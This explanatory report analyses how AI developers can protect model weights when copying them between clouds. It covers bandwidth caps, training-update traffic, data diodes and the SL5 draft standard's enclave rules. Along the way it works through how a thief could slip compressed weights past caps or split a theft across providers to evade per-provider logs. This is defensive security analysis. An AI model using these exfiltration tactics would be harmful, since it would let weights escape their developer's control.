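A cap on outbound traffic protects a serving site because normal traffic there is small compared with the weights. On a route for copying checkpoints between clouds, the normal traffic is the weights, so the developer can't set the cap below the size of a checkpoint without blocking its own releases.

Under the 1-terabyte daily cap, releasing the 2-terabyte model would take two days. Some developers might accept that delay a few times a year. To deliver the model in an hour, the developer would have to raise the cap to a rate of 48 terabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could send out a copy compressed to one-sixteenth of its size in under four minutes.

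Only the site that sends out checkpoints needs a bandwidth cap high enough to let them through. A cloud that receives checkpoints and sends out only answers can keep a low cap on all its outbound traffic. The developer can therefore distribute every release from one site and concentrate its defenses there. If each cloud can forward checkpoints to the others, they all need the high cap.

Using several clouds also weakens tight caps. Every provider that serves the model has a complete copy, so a thief with access to more than one can take a different part from each. With five providers, each capped at 1 terabyte a day, a thief using 10% of each cap would collect the uncompressed model in 4 days, instead of the 20 it would take from one provider. Breaking into five clouds is much harder than breaking into one, but the theft is also harder to detect, because each provider's records would show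 only a fifth of it. The developer therefore has to add up the traffic across providers itself.

### Updates during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning creates a much bigger problem if the machines that attempt tasks are in a different cloud from the ones that adjust the weights, because weight updates may then have to cross between clouds every few minutes. A developer that accepts slightly outdated weights can send updates less often. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its interval. The figures below are based on an assumed interval of five minutes, or 288 updates a day.

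| What the developer sends | Size of one update | Traffic per day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 576 TB |
| Only the weights that changed | About 49 GB | 14 TB |
| A small adapter | 6.4 GB | 1.8 TB |

The second row relies on rounding. Each weight in the example is 16 bits, and in a common 16-bit format the values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Adjustments late in training are often tiny. If each one moves a weight by 0.000001, only about one weight in 60 reaches the next value the format can express. The training machines keep a more precise version so that the small steps add up, but the other machines must receive only the 16 billion or so weights that changed. At three bytes each, for the new value and its position, that comes to 49 gigabytes. Larger adjustments would make the saving much smaller.

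An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that modifies a fixed model. In low-rank adaptation, the best-known method, two thin matrices represent the changes to a large one. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, two matrices of 10,000 by 16 contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the original 100 million. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model takes up 6.4 gigabytes. A small adapter can't express every change that full training could make.

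Partial updates are nearly worthless to someone who intercepts them, because they only work with the rest of the model, but sending them still requires a cap loose enough for a thief to steal the model. Even the adapters need 1.8 terabytes a day, and a thief could use 7% of that to send out a copy of the model, compressed 16-fold, in one day. The simplest solution is to keep each run inside one provider's secured network, so that the updates never pass through the capped connection. If that isn't possible, the developer can at least keep a tight cap on the cloud that attempts the tasks, which only has to send back text and scores.

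### Letting checkpoints through safely

Anthropic has documented bandwidth caps, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly sign-in for privileged cloud identities. It hasn't said how any of these apply to copies between clouds. The other measures below, and the use of two-person approval to open a link, are inferences about what a developer could do.

The developer could keep the ordinary cap for most traffic and send encrypted checkpoints over a separate path. A sealing machine would encrypt each checkpoint and sign every piece, and a gateway would forward only pieces with a valid signature. The signature would let the gateway distinguish these checkpoints from weights that a thief had encrypted. To use this path, a thief would have to take over the sealing machine or steal its signing key. Since that machine handles the unencrypted weights, it should have no other way to send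 data out. The path could also carry training updates, but the sealing machine would then be exposed for weeks at a time.

One-way flow mainly protects the cloud that receives the weights, and does nothing to protect the cloud that sends them. If the link carries data only towards the receiving cloud, an intruder there can't use it to send weights out. One-way flow is hard to enforce on an ordinary network, because the receiving machine normally confirms that each batch of data has arrived. For a 2-terabyte copy, the confirmations can total more than 20 gigabytes, the size of the weights after 100-fold compression. A thief couldn't fill all of that with stolen data without disrupting the copy, but a simple allowance for replies would still let too much data out. Strict one-way transfer needs software that works without replies, for example by sending extra data from which the receiver can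 repair errors.

Scheduled windows suit releases better than training, because training updates every five minutes leave no useful gap between windows. If the developer opens the path for an hour six times a year, it is closed more than 99.9% of the time, and security staff can watch it closely when it is open. The developer should also limit the number of bytes in each window, with very little margin. A 5% margin on a 2-terabyte checkpoint is 100 gigabytes, enough for a copy compressed 20-fold.

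Requiring approval from two people would make it harder for one insider or one stolen account to open the path. Under Anthropic's 2025 system, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, which expires automatically. This procedure would work for a handful of releases, but nobody could properly review 288 updates a day, so people would have to approve a whole training run at once. Approval also doesn't help if an intruder takes over the copy program afterwards.

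Finally, the developer can compare how many bytes left one cloud with how many arrived in the other. If 2.1 terabytes left Amazon and 2 terabytes arrived at Google, 100 gigabytes went somewhere else. Both counts have to measure the same thing. Packet headers add about 3% to the size of a file, or 55 gigabytes for this checkpoint, so comparing network traffic at one end with file sizes at the other could hide a compressed copy of the weights. Logs that record only a sample of the packets are also too imprecise for this comparison.

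The developer would have to make this comparison every minute or so to have a chance of interrupting a theft. It can't do this itself for a copy handed to Amazon Bedrock, because it has no access to the service's logs.

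## The SL5 draft standard: no network link between weight enclaves

Letting a checkpoint through a bandwidth cap always opens a network path, even if only for an hour, that an intruder can try to use. The SL5 draft standard, which covers a developer's most sensitive models, prohibits direct network links between the isolated areas that hold weights, so a full checkpoint has to travel between buildings on an encrypted drive.

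### RAND's security levels and the SL5 Task Force

The name comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report in which RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels. A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop a particular kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
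| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable hacking institutions, mainly those of states |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says RAND recommends the two highest levels for models with dangerous capabilities.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into rules that companies can follow. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, hosts the group. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's main products are a draft standard and a roadmap.

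Thiergart and colleagues published the draft as version 0.1 in March 2026, after working with about 100 security engineers and other specialists. They thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The acknowledgments were still incomplete and named no current employee of Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which own many of the buildings the rules would affect.

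The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The rules protect "covered models", which are the ones a developer decides need this level of security. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model they expect to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers.

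The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to do so.

### Two networks, one inside the other

The outer network, called the SL5 network, is for developing and training covered models and using them internally. It has no connection to any outside network, but it can join offices and data centres in different cities. Each link between sites needs at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

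Inside this network are the weight enclaves, which contain every machine that works directly with the weights, whether for training, serving or studying the model. Four rules limit what can leave an enclave:

- Each enclave has to be in a single physical facility.
- Enclaves at different facilities can't have a direct network connection.
- Hardware has to cap the enclave's outbound bandwidth.
- Any transfer too large for the cap has to go by encrypted physical media.

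Thiergart and colleagues don't define "facility". The word most naturally means one building, but they also require hardened, alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, including traffic between buildings. An enclave might therefore be able to span neighbouring buildings on one campus.

They also leave the size of the cap open, to depend on the size of the model and the attacker. As an illustration, suppose the developer wants the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take a year, even if the thief compresses it 16 times and uses the whole cap:

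125 gigabytes ÷ 365 days ≈ 342 megabytes a day

That allows about 114,000 pages of uncompressed text, which may be enough for a research team reading the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only an experiment plan for a less capable model to carry out. A thief who got the weights past the cap would still have to get them out of the SL5 network.

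### What a developer with several clouds would have to give up

Thiergart and colleagues don't discuss particular cloud products. Applying their rules to the arrangements that developers can use today gives the following results for a covered model:

| Arrangement | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Private link between enclaves in two clouds | Forbidden |
| Copying with Google's Storage Transfer Service or AWS DataSync | Forbidden, because the service's machines are outside the SL5 network |
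| Copy program that signs in through identity federation | Forbidden if it uses the clouds' ordinary sign-in and storage services |
| Encrypted checkpoint sent over the internet | Forbidden, however strong the encryption |
| Sale through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry | Forbidden, because customers connect from outside |
| Building rented from a provider | Possible if the building, staff and chips all comply |

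The ban on sales is the largest change. A developer could not offer a covered model to the public even from its own data centres, because the SL5 network can't contain anything the public can reach. It could still sell less sensitive models as usual.

An ordinary cloud region would fail the draft standard in several other ways. The provider manages its machines remotely, which is an outside connection. Its technicians would need the draft's highest personnel clearance to enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The walls, floor and ceiling must meet an applicable part of the rules US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms, and racks holding covered models need shielding against radio emissions.

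A cloud provider could set aside a building with no outside network connection. Amazon and Microsoft already run isolated cloud regions for classified US government work. A developer could use one such building from Amazon and another from Google, but would have to move full checkpoints between them on physical drives.

### Carrying a checkpoint by hand

Thiergart and colleagues require "appropriate physical safeguards" for the drives but don't describe the journey. Combining their other rules with the encryption methods described earlier, it could go like this:

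1. Two authorised people approve the export. At least one is a custodian, a person with the highest clearance.
2. A machine inside the first enclave rearranges the weights for the destination's chips, encrypts them and writes them to drives.
3. Guarded couriers take the drives to the second building.
4. Staff there check the signature on every piece and load the encrypted files. The weights become readable only inside the accelerators.

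The decryption key is 32 bytes, so it fits under any practical cap. The developer can encrypt it for the destination's hardware and send it over the SL5 network after the drives arrive intact. If a courier loses a drive, the developer can destroy the key and make a new copy of the weights.

The delay would hardly matter for a release. If the whole journey takes 12 hours, carrying a 2-terabyte checkpoint is equivalent to a connection of about 370 megabits per second, and carrying ten together is equivalent to about 3.7 gigabits per second.

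Without a network link, the weak point becomes the people and machines that handle the drives. The export procedure requires a machine that can write complete copies of the weights, and someone could walk out with a copy. Drives can also bring malware into the destination. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, call moving data into isolated systems by USB drive "cumbersome and insecure". The two-person rule reduces the risk of theft, and checking signatures before opening any file reduces the risk of malware.

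### Training across sites

Large training runs usually combine results from all their accelerators every few seconds or minutes. If the accelerators are in two enclaves, a courier is too slow, and the cap is too low for even small updates. The 6.4-gigabyte adapter from the earlier example would take 19 days to send at 342 megabytes a day.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which each site would train its own copy of the model for a day, then exchange gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) with the other sites on drives and merge the changes. At one update every five minutes, the copies would go through 288 updates between exchanges and could drift far apart. The draft does not test whether the merged model would perform well.

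A developer could avoid merging by adjusting the weights in only one enclave. A courier would bring the second enclave a new checkpoint each day, and machines there would use it to attempt tasks. The results would return on the next trip. If the journey took 12 hours, the weights would be 12 hours old on arrival and 36 hours old when the next set replaced them. Whether weights that old still produce useful attempts depends on how fast the model is changing.

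Keeping each training run in one enclave would avoid these problems, but it would limit the largest run to what the largest compliant facility can support. That is a disadvantage if rivals can link several sites.

### Can a long-distance link ever be secure?

Thiergart and colleagues list long-distance links between weight enclaves as an open question. They aren't sure that any such link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several validated encryption devices in series, and they ask for security analysis and ideas for training without these links.

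The draft standard allows long-distance links in the wider SL5 network because much less is at stake there. If a state broke both encryption devices on one of those links, it could read research code and the model's answers, but the enclave's cap on outgoing data would limit how much of the weights it could get. A link between enclaves would have to be fast enough to carry whole checkpoints, so the same failure could expose all the weights in minutes.

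Better equipment might help. The draft requires encryption devices to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The US National Security Agency certifies stronger devices, but only governments and their contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether commercial devices are good enough. The hardened conduit they require for enclave traffic is meant for nearby buildings, so it helps little between cities.

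### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 building that serves a finished model but doesn't train one. The design separates the system into strictly divided parts and uses data diodes, network devices that can physically send data in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified.

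A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in its software can change its rules. Story and den Besten built a simple diode from two devices that convert network signals to light, which cost them about $70. They joined the devices with optical fibre through a splitter and taped over the receiver's transmitting port. The splitter sends some of the sender's light back to it, because the sender won't work without an incoming signal. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, which is still very little compared with the cost of an AI data centre.

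Reliable software is harder to write, because the receiver can't request lost data again. In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program processed data too slowly. The basic tool netcat completed only 93.89% of its transfers, while two other tools became reliable after the researchers changed their settings. The researchers' own program sends extra copies of the data to make up for losses.

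The direction of a diode determines what it protects. A diode pointing into the building lets questions in and nothing out, so the weights stay secret even if an intruder controls every machine inside. But the building also has to send out answers, and an outgoing diode would carry weights just as readily, so the rest of the design has to keep weights away from it.

RAND doesn't explain in its summary how the weights enter the building. An incoming diode could carry them. Even at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of Story and den Besten's equipment, sending a 2-terabyte checkpoint twice would take under nine hours. Staff could also bring the weights in on drives. Either method suits a building that serves one finished model, because new weights only have to enter when the developer replaces the model.

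The SL5 draft doesn't require diodes, and the rule as written forbids a diode between two enclaves because it would still be a network connection. The diode also wouldn't protect the sending enclave, which would need a fast outbound connection. But a diode could make deliveries by drive safer. Staff could plug the drive into a machine outside the receiving enclave and send the files in through the diode, so that malicious software on the drive would have no way to send the weights back.

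RAND says companies can build these centres today with proven technology, while Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators lack some of the protections they want. Part of the difference may be that RAND's centres have a narrower purpose. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use, and it accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

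### The case against, and the argument for starting early

Cost is an obvious objection to the draft, which doesn't estimate it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. It draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other organisations. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which discloses that it sells related services and could profit from the recommendations. Even so, the need for public money would explain why no company has announced that it will meet SL5.

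The rules would also slow research. Engineers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there must be tested and signed first. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the delay by allowing quick experiments elsewhere in the SL5 network, but everyone who uses that network has to work from a secure room without wireless devices. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study on protecting research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues expect similar burdens at the highest security levels, including limits on remote work, travel and communication. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want stronger protection that doesn't slow development.

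The hardest objection for a company like Anthropic is that its long contracts commit it to clouds whose ordinary regions can't meet the draft's rules. It could keep using those regions for less sensitive models, but it would need separate buildings for the models the draft covers.

Companies could also adopt a weaker version and call it SL5. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

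Their answer to the practical objections is that developers don't have to accept all these restrictions now. The first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff, so that a company can still choose SL5 later. Brookings, a US think tank, makes a similar point about where data centers are built in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), warning that today's investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

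The argument is convincing for buildings and chips, and it also applies to the ban on links. Although a developer can unplug a cable in an afternoon, a company that has designed its training around fast connections between sites would have to redesign it or fit each run into one building, and it could hardly do either in six months. Developers that want to keep the option open therefore need to test slower forms of distributed training before they need them.

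The target date may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. That would be 2027 or early 2028, before the Task Force expects developers to be ready.

The SL5 draft's rules have changed little since March. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition on 4 June 2026, but it is still version 0.1, and its *Security Architecture Overview* still includes the rules on single facilities, physical media and paired encryption devices. In July the US standards agency, NIST, issued a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. No developer has publicly committed to separating its enclaves as the SL5 draft requires.
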